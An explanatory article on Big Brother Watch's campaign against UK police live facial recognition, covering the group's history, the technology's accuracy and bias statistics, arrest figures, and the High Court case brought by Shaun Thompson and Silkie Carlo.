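# Big Brother Watch under Silkie Carlo: the UK campaign against police facial recognition

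## What is Big Brother Watch, and what does it want done about facial recognition?

Big Brother Watch is a British group that campaigns on privacy, free speech and state surveillance. It takes its name from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Matthew Elliott founded it in 2009, and Alex Deane was its first director. Elliott also ran the TaxPayers' Alliance, a pressure group for lower taxes, and later the Vote Leave campaign. Silkie Carlo has directed Big Brother Watch since January 2018. The group's best-known campaign opposes police use of live facial recognition (LFR), in which cameras scan the faces of passers-by and immediately compare them with a list of people the police want to find.

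### Origins, ownership and money

The group started on the political right. Biteback Publishing, in *hear ye hear ye yar civil liberties be under threat*, described it as a campaign "from the founders of the TaxPayers' Alliance" and Deane as a former chief of staff to David Cameron. Its office was at 55 Tufton Street in Westminster, home to several right-wing think tanks. But it looked for allies on the left from the start. Cunliffe wrote in *Big Brother Watch’s Silkie Carlo* (2021), a New Statesman profile, that the Labour socialist Tony Benn and the Conservative David Davis both spoke at its launch.

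Elliott left the company's board in October 2015, according to its entry in the official Companies House register, *BIG BROTHER WATCH LIMITED*. The office moved to Vauxhall in May 2019. Big Brother Watch's *Our team* lists Lord Strasburger, who fought surveillance bills alongside the Liberal Democrats, as chair of the board. The other members are Davis, the barrister Julianne Kerr Morrison and Ali Ghaffari, a former chief operating officer of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group.

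Legally, the group is a private company with shareholders. Companies House's *Filing history for BIG BROTHER WATCH LIMITED* shows that Strasburger and Mark Littlewood, then head of the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, registered as the company's controllers in August 2021. Littlewood gave up control in February 2025 and Ghaffari took it on that November, according to Endole's *Big Brother Watch Limited*, which republishes Companies House data. At the end of 2024 the company had eight employees and net assets of about £650,000, up from about £390,000 a year before.

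Big Brother Watch gets most of its money from members of the public, according to its *Funding* page, which also lists a current grant from the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust and past ones from Open Society Foundations, the cosmetics company Lush and others. Its accounts can't confirm the share that comes from donations, because it files the short version that the law allows for very small firms, which leaves out turnover. The available outside data fits the claim. 360Giving's *Big Brother Watch* page lists four grants from the Rowntree trust between 2019 and 2024, worth £272,103 in all, or roughly £50,000 a year, which is far too little to pay eight people.

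### Carlo, and how the group works

Carlo came to the job from Liberty, the UK's oldest human rights organisation. As a senior advocacy officer there, she led its work on technology and human rights and launched a legal challenge to mass surveillance powers. Before that she worked for the official legal defence fund of Edward Snowden, the American intelligence contractor who exposed mass surveillance in 2013. Big Brother Watch (2017) announced her appointment in December 2017, to succeed its chief executive, Renate Samson. By then police had been testing live facial recognition in public for over a year, and the group was already observing the tests.

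Observation is still a large part of Big Brother Watch's method. At Notting Hill Carnival in 2017, observers from the group, Liberty and StopWatch talked to people in the crowd and to the officers running the system. The officers said they had stopped about five wrongly matched people in a single day. Big Brother Watch has since reported seeing Metropolitan Police officers stop frightened children in school uniform after false alerts and take their fingerprints. These accounts come from a campaign group with a case to make, but Peter Fussey, the independent reviewer of the Met's trials, also witnessed one of the stops involving children and remarked on the child's distress.

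Big Brother Watch gets its figures mainly through freedom of information requests. It used more than 50 for its first big report on facial recognition, "Face Off", published as Big Brother Watch's *The Lawless Growth of Facial Recognition in UK policing* (2018). The replies showed that the Home Office had given South Wales Police £2.6 million for the technology, and that the force was keeping pictures of 2,451 wrongly matched people for a year. None of the 35 forces that answered could say how many photographs of innocent people it held. The report's headline figure was that 98% of the Met's matches had been wrong, which is a share of alerts, not of all faces scanned. The report also wrongly gives 15 arrests in South Wales as 0.005% of matches, when on its own figures the share is closer to 0.6%.

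Big Brother Watch uses research such as "Face Off" in its campaigning. Before the 2017 carnival, it and 12 other organisations signed a joint letter that unsuccessfully asked the Met to call off the deployment. It later took "Face Off" to Parliament, where the Labour frontbenchers Diane Abbott and Louise Haigh agreed to speak at the launch. Big Brother Watch's *“Dangerous and inaccurate” police facial recognition exposed* (2018) named 15 organisations, itself included, that wanted police to stop. Carlo began a legal challenge to the Met that July. She later brought another with Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the Met's cameras had wrongly matched. They lost in the High Court in 2026 and are appealing.

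Its casework also covers shops, where private companies run similar systems. The group supported a teenager whom staff at a Home Bargains store searched and banned after a false match, and a 62-year-old woman who was put on a shop watchlist over paracetamol worth 39 pence. It complained to the data protection regulator about Facewatch, the firm that supplies many of these systems. The regulator found in 2023 that Facewatch's policies had broken the law, but only gave advice. The group also lobbies. Big Brother Watch's *Impact in 2025* reports oral evidence to four parliamentary committees and more than 200,000 petition signatures that year.

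### How the technology works

A live deployment runs through these steps:

1. Officers draw up a watchlist of images of the people they are looking for, and load it into the system.
2. A camera films a street or an entrance, and the software finds each face in the picture.
3. The software turns each face into a template, a string of numbers that represents the position, size and shape of its features.
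4. It compares that template with the template of every face on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score.
5. If a score reaches the similarity threshold, the system sends officers an alert. The police choose the threshold. A higher one produces fewer false alerts but lets more of the people on the watchlist walk past.
6. An officer compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person.
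7. The system deletes the template of anyone who set off no alert.

The system therefore outputs the likelihood of a match, which a person has to judge. Deletion applies only to people the system did not flag. In its 2026 submission to the Home Office, Big Brother Watch objects that police keep photographs of people it flagged, even when officers take no further action.

Retrospective facial recognition uses the same comparison after the event. An officer takes a still from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media and searches for that face in a stored collection, usually custody photographs. How far the search intrudes depends on whose pictures are in the collection, because nobody is scanned in the street. In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs one person with a handheld device, and the software checks the face against a database to identify them.

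### How far police use had spread by the end of 2026

In February 2026 Big Brother Watch counted ten police forces that owned live facial recognition and used it regularly. Most deployments use vans, but the Met has also tried fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, and the group expects them to stay. In January, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood announced that the number of vans would increase fivefold.

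More forces use live facial recognition than own the equipment, because forces lend it to each other. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned their first deployment for 25 November in Bath, using cameras and expertise from South Wales Police. According to local reports collected in Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026), police in Norwich used the technology for the first time that month, scanning more than 7,000 people without a match, and Sussex Police stopped four people during a deployment in Brighton.

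Retrospective searching is older, and forces do it out of public view. It began with custody pictures in the Police National Database and forces' own collections. The news organisation Liberty Investigates then found that police had been searching the passport database since at least 2019. That database covers 46 million passport holders, according to Big Brother Watch's submission. Handheld checks are the newest kind of facial recognition in London. Big Brother Watch (2026) responded on 20 November to the Met's announcement that 100 officers were testing them. South Wales Police already used them, and according to the group's research, black and Asian people made up almost a quarter of those scanned there, compared with 7% of the population.

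All of this has happened without an Act of Parliament on facial recognition. The government has now promised one in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, which announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

### The case the group put to the Home Office

The group's February submission, which answered a Home Office consultation on what such a law should contain, is the fullest statement of its position.

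Under an old rule of British policing, people whom the police do not suspect of anything generally do not have to tell an officer who they are (drivers are an exception). Big Brother Watch argues that live facial recognition reverses this by checking everybody first. The comparison with an identity check is inexact in one respect, because a passer-by who matches nobody stays anonymous. The system establishes only that their face is not on the list. The argument is stronger for someone the system wrongly flags, who then has to persuade an officer that the software is mistaken. It is strongest for the handheld device, whose purpose is to identify people.

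The group also claims that indiscriminate mass surveillance "can never be a proportionate interference with human rights". Proportionality normally means weighing an intrusion against what it achieves, but by saying "never" the group rules that out in advance. The more specific complaints in the submission are easier to defend. Police can put someone on a watchlist without first knocking on their door. They can choose a location because one person on the list is likely to be there, which in practice lets them pick the busiest street. People can avoid one van but not cameras in every town centre. Each of these points supports strict rules at least as much as a ban.

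The group also warns of a chilling effect on protest, and lists occasions when police used the cameras near demonstrators: outside an arms fair in Cardiff, at the 2023 British Grand Prix and at the King's coronation. These examples show that police use the technology around protests, but not how many people stayed at home because of it.

Big Brother Watch insists on primary legislation, meaning an Act that Parliament debates and votes on. Statutes already govern police use of DNA and fingerprints, but forces using facial recognition rely on their common law powers and on general human rights, data protection and equality law, and write their own policies within those limits. The Met, for example, counts as "serious" any recordable offence for which an adult could get a year in prison, a definition the group considers so wide as to be useless. It wants the Act itself to name the offences,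 so that a later government could not widen the use of the cameras just by raising sentences. The Ada Lovelace Institute's independent legal review and a House of Lords committee also found the present legal position inadequate, though the Lords committee asked for a law to regulate live facial recognition rather than a ban.

The demands differ for each kind of use:

| Use | What the group asks for |
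|---|---|
| Live | Prohibition, or the EU AI Act as the minimum standard. If police do use it: only for suspects in sexual, violent, terrorism and burglary offences; only after other ways of finding them have failed; only where specific intelligence links the person to the place; with approval beforehand from a judge or independent authority, except in real emergencies |
| Retrospective | The same list of offences; less intrusive methods first; searches only of databases of known offenders, so no passport, driving licence or digital ID photographs; independent approval where images come from outside the police; no use of commercial face search engines |
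| Operator-initiated | Use only in "exceptional cases", with no list of offences |
| Shops, councils and other bodies | A ban on mass use in places open to the public, and on partnerships in which private firms run searches for the police |

The group wants a single regulator to oversee all of these, with powers to demand information, set testing standards and seek injunctions. Its proposals are least detailed on handheld checks. It criticises at length South Wales Police's policy, which lets officers scan people who seem to be at risk of harm or who cannot give their details, but it does not say which cases would count as exceptional.

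### A ban and the European rule are different demands

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack. The third exception covers searches for suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape, kidnapping or armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each use must be strictly necessary and approved in advance by a court or an independent authority whose decision binds the police. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. The exceptions apply only in member states that write them into their own law,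 and states can choose stricter rules.

Under the European rule, much British practice would have to stop. The Met's threshold is one year in prison, compared with four under the European rule, and forces would need outside approval that they do not need today. But when French or German police use an exception, the system still scans everyone who walks past, however short the watchlist. Fewer deployments mean fewer people are scanned in total, but an innocent passer-by at any one of them is in the same position as one in Croydon. Anyone who believes mass scanning can never be proportionate has to reject the European rule too.

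The group's fallback terms also do not match the Act they are meant to build on. The submission describes only the exception for suspects, and asks that police never search for victims or witnesses, which would rule out the European exception for abducted children. It suggests limiting searches to people who could expect four years in prison, a much stricter test than the Act's, which looks at whether the offence carries a four-year maximum. But it accepts burglary as grounds for a search, which the European list does not include.

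The group's public demand has also shifted. In 2018 it wanted authorities to stop using the cameras immediately, and in its *New report says Government should “urgently stop live facial recognition”* (2023) it wanted them "urgently banned". After the High Court defeat in 2026, Carlo said in a Big Brother Watch statement that live facial recognition "should be reserved for the most serious cases", and that the appeal would seek that. In November the group asked police to halt new deployments at least until Parliament has passed a law. A campaigner can reasonably ask for a ban and settle for tight limits, and a court case about whether the Met's policy is lawful was never likely to deliver a ban. But a minister drafting the bill has to choose between the two, because limiting use to the "most serious cases" would keep some of the vans that a ban would take off the road.

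## How accurate, fair and useful is police live facial recognition?

Parliament's choice between a ban and strict limits depends partly on how often the cameras pick out the wrong person, which people they get wrong, and whether the arrests justify scanning everybody else. Big Brother Watch and the Metropolitan Police have disputed the error rate since 2018, mostly by quoting different percentages for the same mistakes.

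### Two percentages for the same mistakes

The group's 98% figure from 2018 is the share of alerts that were false. The police instead divide false alerts by all the faces the cameras scanned, which gives a far smaller number.

Both figures can be true. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) puts the older software's error rate at about one false alert per 1,000 passers-by. If 10,000 people walk past and one of them is on the watchlist, the system will flag about ten people by mistake. Even if it also flags the person on the watchlist, ten of its eleven alerts, or 91%, are false. The police can still truthfully say that 99.9% of people not on the watchlist walked past without triggering an alert.

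The share of alerts that are false matters most to an officer deciding how far to trust an alert, and to the person the officer is about to stop. The share of faces wrongly flagged gives an ordinary passer-by's odds of being flagged. The first measure also depends on who is in the street. If nobody on the watchlist walks past, every alert is false, however good the software. So the 98% figure fairly described how reliable alerts were in 2018, but it was a poor guide to how often the software confused two faces.

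False alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to deployment records examined by the news site South West Londoner.

### What the laboratory measured

Mansfield's study, from the UK's official measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, is the main independent test of the Met's system. It covers NEC's NeoFace V4, the software that the Met and South Wales Police were both using. In July and August 2022 the researchers sent 405 volunteers through the crowds at five real deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Most of the volunteers were extras from acting agencies, and some were police cadets. Each wore a barcoded badge, which staff scanned after every walk, so the researchers knew who had passed the camera and when.

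They later replayed the video through the software. With the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist, they could count how often it recognised them. When the list held only 178,000 custody photographs of other people, any match to a volunteer was a mistake. This list was far longer than any police watchlist had been, because errors are rare and a normal list would have produced too few to study. The team then scaled the number of false alerts down in proportion to the length of the list, so a list a tenth as long would produce a tenth as many.

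At a threshold of 0.6, the software's default, Mansfield estimated a false positive rate of 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000 people, for a watchlist of 10,000 images. For 1,000 images it was 0.002%, or 1 in 60,000. The results before scaling show how much depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Listed people recognised | Walks with a false match | People falsely matched (Asian / Black / white) |
|---|---|---|---|
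| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 / 11 / 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 / 22 / 3 |

(The 1 in 6,000 estimate uses adjusted face-detection settings, which at 0.6 raised recognition to 89% and false matches to 0.30%.)

At 0.64 the system missed about a fifth of the listed people who walked through its field of view.

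### What happened on the street

The Met kept its threshold at 0.6 from January 2020 until June 2024, tried 0.62 for part of July, and has used 0.64 since 25 July 2024. Holgate and Farbey (2026) give the results in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court judgment in Carlo's case. From 1 January to 10 September 2024 the Met recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of its alerts were false. Both figures count the same errors, so either side could accurately have quoted them as 0.003% of faces or 2.1% of alerts. In the rest of 2024 the system produced 453 alerts, none of them false. From 1 January to 10 October 2025 it produced 12 false alerts.

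The record for 2026 is similar. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October. Its rows add up to about 4.65 million faces and 2,878 alerts. Of those alerts, 17 were false, which is 0.6% of alerts, or one for every 273,000 faces. About 50 more are listed as true but "unconfirmed". If all of those were wrong, about 2.3% of alerts would have been false. Over the two days of the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, the Met logged one false alert out of 221, from about 293,000 faces, compared with about five mistaken stops in one day at the 2017 carnival.

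These results are much better than the laboratory's estimate. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the court case, counted 1,707,194 people scanned in 130 deployments between 11 September 2024 and 10 May 2025. At 1 in 6,000, about 285 of them should have set off false alerts. The Met's watchlists averaged 15,537 images rather than 10,000, which raises the expected number to about 440. The Met recorded at most 12, its total for the longer period up to October 2025.

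Part of the explanation is that the 1 in 6,000 rate applies to a threshold of 0.6, and the Met was using 0.64. The laboratory saw no false matches at 0.64, but 4,000 walks are too few to measure such a rare error. That result is statistically compatible with true rates that would have produced anywhere from zero to about 110 false alerts in the Commission's crowd.

The threshold can't explain all of the gap, though. The Met was still using 0.6 for most of January to September 2024, and its recorded error rate was already less than a fifth of the laboratory's. The make-up of the test probably accounts for some of the difference. Seven volunteers produced all the false matches at 0.6, and they walked past repeatedly, so a different group of 405 people might have produced quite a different rate. Black and Asian volunteers, who set off all of those matches, also made more than half of the walks.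 The counting differs too, because the researchers knew who every volunteer was, whereas police record a false alert on the street only if an officer realises it is false.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), which announced the force's annual report, says that officers did not stop four of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. The force also says it has never arrested anyone because of a false live alert. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that Big Brother Watch has pointed to a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Both statements could be accurate, since the Met's covers only its own live system and police forces also make arrests after retrospective searches.

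The group now puts less weight on the error rate. Big Brother Watch (2025), its reply to the annual report, began by objecting to the scanning of three million people in London in a year, an objection that would remain however much the software improved.

### Does it make more mistakes about Black people?

In Mansfield's tests, the system falsely matched Black people disproportionately often at low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 33 people falsely matched were Black, although Black volunteers made 29% of the walks past the cameras, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. At 0.6 and above, the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant, and Mansfield advised police to stay in that range where they could.

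With only seven people involved, only a very large difference could have been statistically significant, so "not statistically significant" means less than it sounds. Mansfield also used the still photographs to estimate error rates for a typical Met watchlist at a threshold of 0.6. The estimates were about 1 in 4,300 for Black men, 1 in 4,700 for Black women and 1 in 4,600 for Asian men. For Asian women and for white people of either sex, the estimate was below 1 in 10,000. The High Court did not examine any of this. The judges had a Met witness's description of the study, which the claimants did not challenge, but not its text.

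When the study came out, Big Brother Watch (2023) said it confirmed "significant race and sex biases" that police could use settings to mitigate. This is right about race at the lower thresholds but wrong about sex. At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 16 women and 17 men, and it recognised 87% of women on the list against 90% of men, a difference that could easily be chance. The group has better reason to worry about the settings, since each force chooses its own. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023) took a similar position, welcoming the improvement in accuracy but asking for more outside scrutiny.

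According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, eight of the ten people falsely flagged by live facial recognition on the street in the year to September 2025 were Black. Big Brother Watch called this "disturbing". The Met replied that ten is a very small sample and that the imbalance was not statistically significant.

The first half of the Met's answer is fair, but the second is hard to accept without knowing what comparison the force made. If 30% of the people scanned were Black, well above their share of London's population, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people out of ten about once in 600 tries. At 40%, it would happen about once in 80. Eight out of ten would not be unusual if close to half the crowd were Black.

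Ten cases can't show how big the disparity is or what causes it. They are compatible with Black people making up anywhere from about 44% to 97% of false alerts in the long run. The software may be worse at telling some faces apart. The watchlist may also contribute, because someone who resembles many of the people on it has more chances of a false match. Jake Hurfurt, who leads the group's investigations, told South West Londoner that watchlists disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. The site also found that almost half of the 2025 deployments were in wards with a larger Black population than the London average. That alone doesn't establish targeting, because it doesn't account for how many of London's busy, high-crime wards also have above-average Black populations.

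Mansfield suggested that police might run photographs of the test volunteers against a particular watchlist before using it, to see whether false matches would fall unevenly. This check, run on the Met's real lists, would cost fairly little and help separate the effect of the list from the effect of the place. Eight Black people were wrongly flagged out of more than three million faces, so the risk to any one person is small, even if it is unequal.

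The Met's figures also do not measure how other software performs. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* summarises the laboratory's test of a rival live system made by Corsight. The laboratory considered three thresholds on Corsight's own scale and found no statistically significant demographic differences at 55 or 63. The summary does not include such a finding for 50, the lowest threshold.

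Retrospective searching has produced the worst results. In Mansfield's study, NEC's software put the right person at the top of the list in every one of about 4,000 searches, but most of the photographs were decent and the right person was always in the database. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID*, which the Home Office published in December 2025, examined the harder case of searching for someone who isn't in the database. It is the laboratory's test of the software behind searches of the Police National Database. At a low threshold, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women it was 9.9%. The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from another company, IDEMIA, for a new national matching service, and says tests of it showed no statistically significant bias.

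An error in a retrospective facial recognition search harms nobody until an investigator acts on it, and investigators have more time to check a match than an officer on the street. But the evidence of racial bias is much stronger for retrospective searches than for the live facial recognition vans that attract most of the protest.

### Arrests, and what would have happened without the cameras

Police defend LFR mainly by citing arrest numbers. The Met made 962 arrests after LFR deployments between September 2024 and September 2025, and more than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* put the running total above 2,100 in April 2026, and the arrests in the 2026 log add up to about 1,500 by mid-October.

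In response to the annual report, Big Brother Watch said that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. In 2026, just over half of alerts ended in an arrest. An alert without an arrest isn't necessarily a mistake, because watchlists include people living under court conditions. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, the Met stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The cameras had correctly identified the other 27 too. Accuracy figures can't settle whether stopping them was useful supervision or harassment, which is a question about policing policy.

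The arrest count shows that the cameras find people, but not how many of them the police would have found anyway, or how soon. One woman arrested in Croydon had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years, so it is reasonable to credit the camera. A home visit might have worked just as well for someone who missed a court date last month and still lives at the same address, and Big Brother Watch complains that police don't have to try one first. A fair test would put a random half of a large group of people wanted for similar offences on the watchlists for six months, then compare how many in each half the police arrested, how quickly, and how many hours of officers' time it took. The Met's published results include no such comparison.

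The Met's strongest claims for LFR come from Croydon, where it ran 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026 with cameras fixed to lampposts and other street furniture instead of a van. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, more than 470,000 people walked past, officers made 173 arrests, and the system produced one false alert. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls fell by 21%. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on LFR for the Met and nationally, cited the fall in crime as a sign of how powerful the tool is.

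That inference is weak. The Met gave no figures for a similar town centre without the cameras, so crime may have been falling there too. It chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and places picked when crime is unusually high tend to improve whatever the police do. It also chose Croydon because earlier deployments there had gone well, so the comparison year included some LFR. At one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras ran for about 100 hours in six months. Removing 173 wanted people from an area might well reduce crime, especially as 61% of the offences behind the arrests had taken place in Croydon. But a before-and-after figure from one place can't separate that effect from everything else that changed.

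British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a railway trial that cost £320,000, Liang reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). The trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. The crowd was about as large as Croydon's, so results depend on where police put the cameras and whom they are looking for, and an average from the Met's chosen hotspots is a poor guide to what would happen at stations or in quieter towns. The Met nevertheless plans to put static cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, has called for a pause (London Assembly, *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause*, 2026) and wants the true costs published.

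### Protest and public opinion

There is less evidence of a chilling effect than there is on errors or arrests. The High Court heard testimony about it but had no measurements. Carlo told the court that she stayed away from a republican demonstration at the King's coronation after the Met announced it would use LFR, and that she avoids the Notting Hill Carnival for the same reason. The Equality and Human Rights Commission warned of the risk to protest, and the Met's own policy requires officers to consider it.

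Measuring how many people the cameras deter from protesting would be difficult, because people who stay at home aren't recorded. But the Met announces most deployments in advance, so researchers could compare turnout at similar marches with and without the cameras, or ask members of campaign groups beforehand whether they plan to go. Until someone does this, the size of the effect is unknown, and Carlo is not a typical protester, since she runs a campaign against the technology.

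The Met says that 85% of Londoners back the use of LFR "to keep them safe", citing a survey by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime. According to the BBC, the question was narrower, and respondents supported using LFR to locate serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts, and people at risk to themselves. The survey is good evidence of support for those uses, but it doesn't show what Londoners think of watchlists of 18,000 images, of using LFR for lesser offences, or of having their own faces scanned on the way to the shops. Someone who shares Carlo's view that LFR should be kept for the most serious cases could have answered yes to at least the first part of the question.

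## What have the courts and the government decided about police facial recognition?

English courts have ruled twice on police use of live facial recognition. The police lost the first case and won the second. Both rulings depended mainly on whether the force's own written rules were clear enough.

### The 2020 ruling against South Wales Police

Ed Bridges, whom South Wales Police had scanned in Cardiff, won his case in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. The case, run by Liberty, not Big Brother Watch, relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The courts accepted that live facial recognition interferes with that right even when the system deletes a face almost at once, because it extracts biometric data that ordinary CCTV does not. Police may interfere with the right only "in accordance with the law". The rules can be in a force's own policy,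 but they must prevent arbitrary decisions, and people must be able to read them and foresee roughly how officers will apply them.

South Wales Police failed that test on two points, which Holgate and Farbey, the judges in Carlo's case, call the "who" and "where" questions. Its watchlists included a category called "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone, and none of its documents gave criteria for choosing a location. The Court of Appeal also found that the force had not done enough to check its software for racial and sex bias, as the public sector equality duty requires.

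Bridges lost on proportionality, though. The Court of Appeal thought that being scanned but not stopped had a negligible effect on a person, and that scanning many people did not give that effect more weight. That reasoning is awkward for Big Brother Watch, which mainly objects to the scale of the scanning, and the High Court normally has to follow the Court of Appeal.

### Shaun Thompson's stop

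On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson walked past an LFR deployment near London Bridge. He is a Black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that patrols areas affected by youth violence. The police mistook him for his brother after the system matched the two men. A court wanted the brother for breach of bail after he was accused of causing Thompson grievous bodily harm.

The officers doubted that they had the right man, but they questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after checking his brother's police record, and a picture of his passport on his phone confirmed who he was. According to Big Brother Watch, the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and officers also inspected him for scars and tattoos. Carlo witnessed the stop. The software's mistake is fairly easy to understand, since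 brothers often look alike, but it is harder to excuse the officers for threatening to arrest him over a match they already doubted.

Thompson and Carlo issued their claim on 24 May 2024. In June the Met asked them to pause it during a "thorough and detailed" review of its LFR policy, and accepted that parts of the existing policy were unclear. It published a new policy on 11 September. The claimants then withdrew their original grounds, the Met paid Thompson a settlement, and the case continued as a challenge to the new policy.

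Big Brother Watch presents the review as a result of the legal action. The dates only partly support this, because the Met had decided on 14 March to review its policy, ten weeks before the claim. The case may still have influenced the new policy's contents. The group also says the Met removed broad watchlist categories covering victims, people at risk of harm and associates of wanted people. It is more accurate to say the Met narrowed the first two, because police can still list vulnerable people and victims of serious crime if specific intelligence suggests they will be near the cameras.

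### What the new policy allows

The Met may openly use LFR for three purposes:

| Purpose | Where | Main groups on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Policing a hotspot for crime or missing people | At the hotspot, or on access routes within about 300 metres | For crime: suspects in the types of offence common at that hotspot, suspects in any serious crime, people wanted by the courts, and people under certain court orders or public protection supervision. For missing people: everyone the Met is looking for as missing |
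| Protecting critical infrastructure, or a public event facing a likely threat | Within about 300 metres, or near the closest transport access points | Suspects in serious crimes or offences that threaten public safety, people with terrorism convictions, people wanted by the courts, and people under relevant bans or orders |
| Acting on specific intelligence | Where a listed person is likely to be | Suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, supervised offenders, missing or vulnerable people, and victims of serious crime |

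The argument in court was about crime hotspots, which are areas 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the speed at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for that part of London. To find them, the Met divides the map into hexagons and scores each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they did and the number of days on which they happened. An authorising officer then approves the main types of offence for the hotspot, from a list that includes terrorism, theft and immigration offences. The officer must refuse the deployment if a less intrusive method would work.

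The Met ranks each place against others in the same command area, so every part of London has hotspots and would still have them if crime halved everywhere.

### The one question before the court

The claimants argued that the policy gave officers too much choice over where to put the cameras, so that using them was not in accordance with the law. They made the same argument under the rights to free expression and assembly. They accepted that the Met has the legal power to use LFR and did not claim that the technology is unlawful in principle, that the Met's use of it is disproportionate, or that the force had breached its equality duty. The judges were therefore not asked to rule on Big Brother Watch's public position that mass scanning can never be proportionate.

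Under this test, a power can be very wide and still be lawful if rules govern how officers use it. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled against a British stop and search power under terrorism law because an officer could use it on a hunch. The UK Supreme Court later upheld a power to search for knives and other weapons, which required a reasonable belief based on evidence and covered a defined area for a limited time. Thompson and Carlo had to show that the Met's hotspot rule was more like the first power than the second.

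### Was 85%, 62% or 7.6% of London open to the cameras?

The claimants instructed Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, to estimate how much of London the hotspot rule covered. Utley put 47% of London inside crime hotspots and another 38% within reach through access routes, a total of 85%. The Met objected that these figures included back gardens, private buildings and the Thames, and that Utley had counted all the land within 300 metres of a hotspot, though the policy allows only actual access routes. Utley then measured only roads and paths, and got 62%. In the Met's own model, 25% of London was inside crime hotspots, and the public space in those hotspots where cameras could stand made up 7.6% of London.

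The last two results aren't directly comparable. Utley's 62% is a share of London's roads and paths, while the Met's 7.6% is usable street space as a share of London's whole area, including the river and gardens. If usable space is spread fairly evenly, the Met's figures imply that about a quarter of it lies inside a hotspot, before counting the access routes. That is much more than 7.6%, but still much less than 62%. Part of the remaining gap could come from the definition of a hotspot, which includes both the quarter of the map with the most crime and the quarter where crime is rising fastest. Together these could cover up to half the map.

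The judges did not need to choose between the figures, because even a precise rule can cover most of a city, so the area covered does not show whether officers can act on a whim. Utley had also examined only one part of the policy, leaving out the limits on watchlists and the proportionality check. The claimants used the estimates to argue that the Met could pick virtually any crowded place, but nobody had asked Utley to study crowds. The Met showed that it had deployed at a hotspot in Thornton Heath where about nine faces a minute passed the camera, compared with 97 at the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush. It also named busy places that were not hotspots, including Tower Bridge and Tate Modern.

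The court refused to admit Utley's reports, which was reasonable given the question the claimants had chosen to argue. The amount of London that police can scan matters far less to that question than to whether the scanning is proportionate, which the claimants had chosen not to argue.

### The ruling on Carlo's evidence

Carlo gave five witness statements. The court had no reason to doubt that she knew a great deal about LFR in London, but her lawyers had not put her forward as an expert. Experts must be impartial, and the judges wrote that she "plainly adopts the role of an advocate". They could consider what she had seen and done, such as watching Thompson's stop, but not her opinions, which made up most of her first statement. They excluded her third and fifth statements entirely.

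Besides opinion, the excluded material included Carlo's accounts of seeing police stop people because they had covered their faces near the cameras, most recently in February 2024. An officer acknowledged to her that covering one's face was legal but called it suspicious. This is useful evidence about how officers treat people who try to opt out, but the court held that it concerned how the Met applied its policy, not whether the policy was clear enough to count as law. The judges also criticised the Met for answering irrelevant evidence with more irrelevant evidence, and excluded the third statement by Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's LFR lead.

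### Why the claimants lost

The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. It held that the Met's rules on why, who and where together prevented arbitrary decisions, and that the proportionality check was a further safeguard. The claimants' barrister, Dan Squires, who had also acted for Bridges, said the check only repeated the law and told officers to follow it. The judges thought it gave practical guidance, for example on cameras near schools, clinics and protests. But a police officer applies the check, and the ruling does not require anyone outside the force to approve a deployment.

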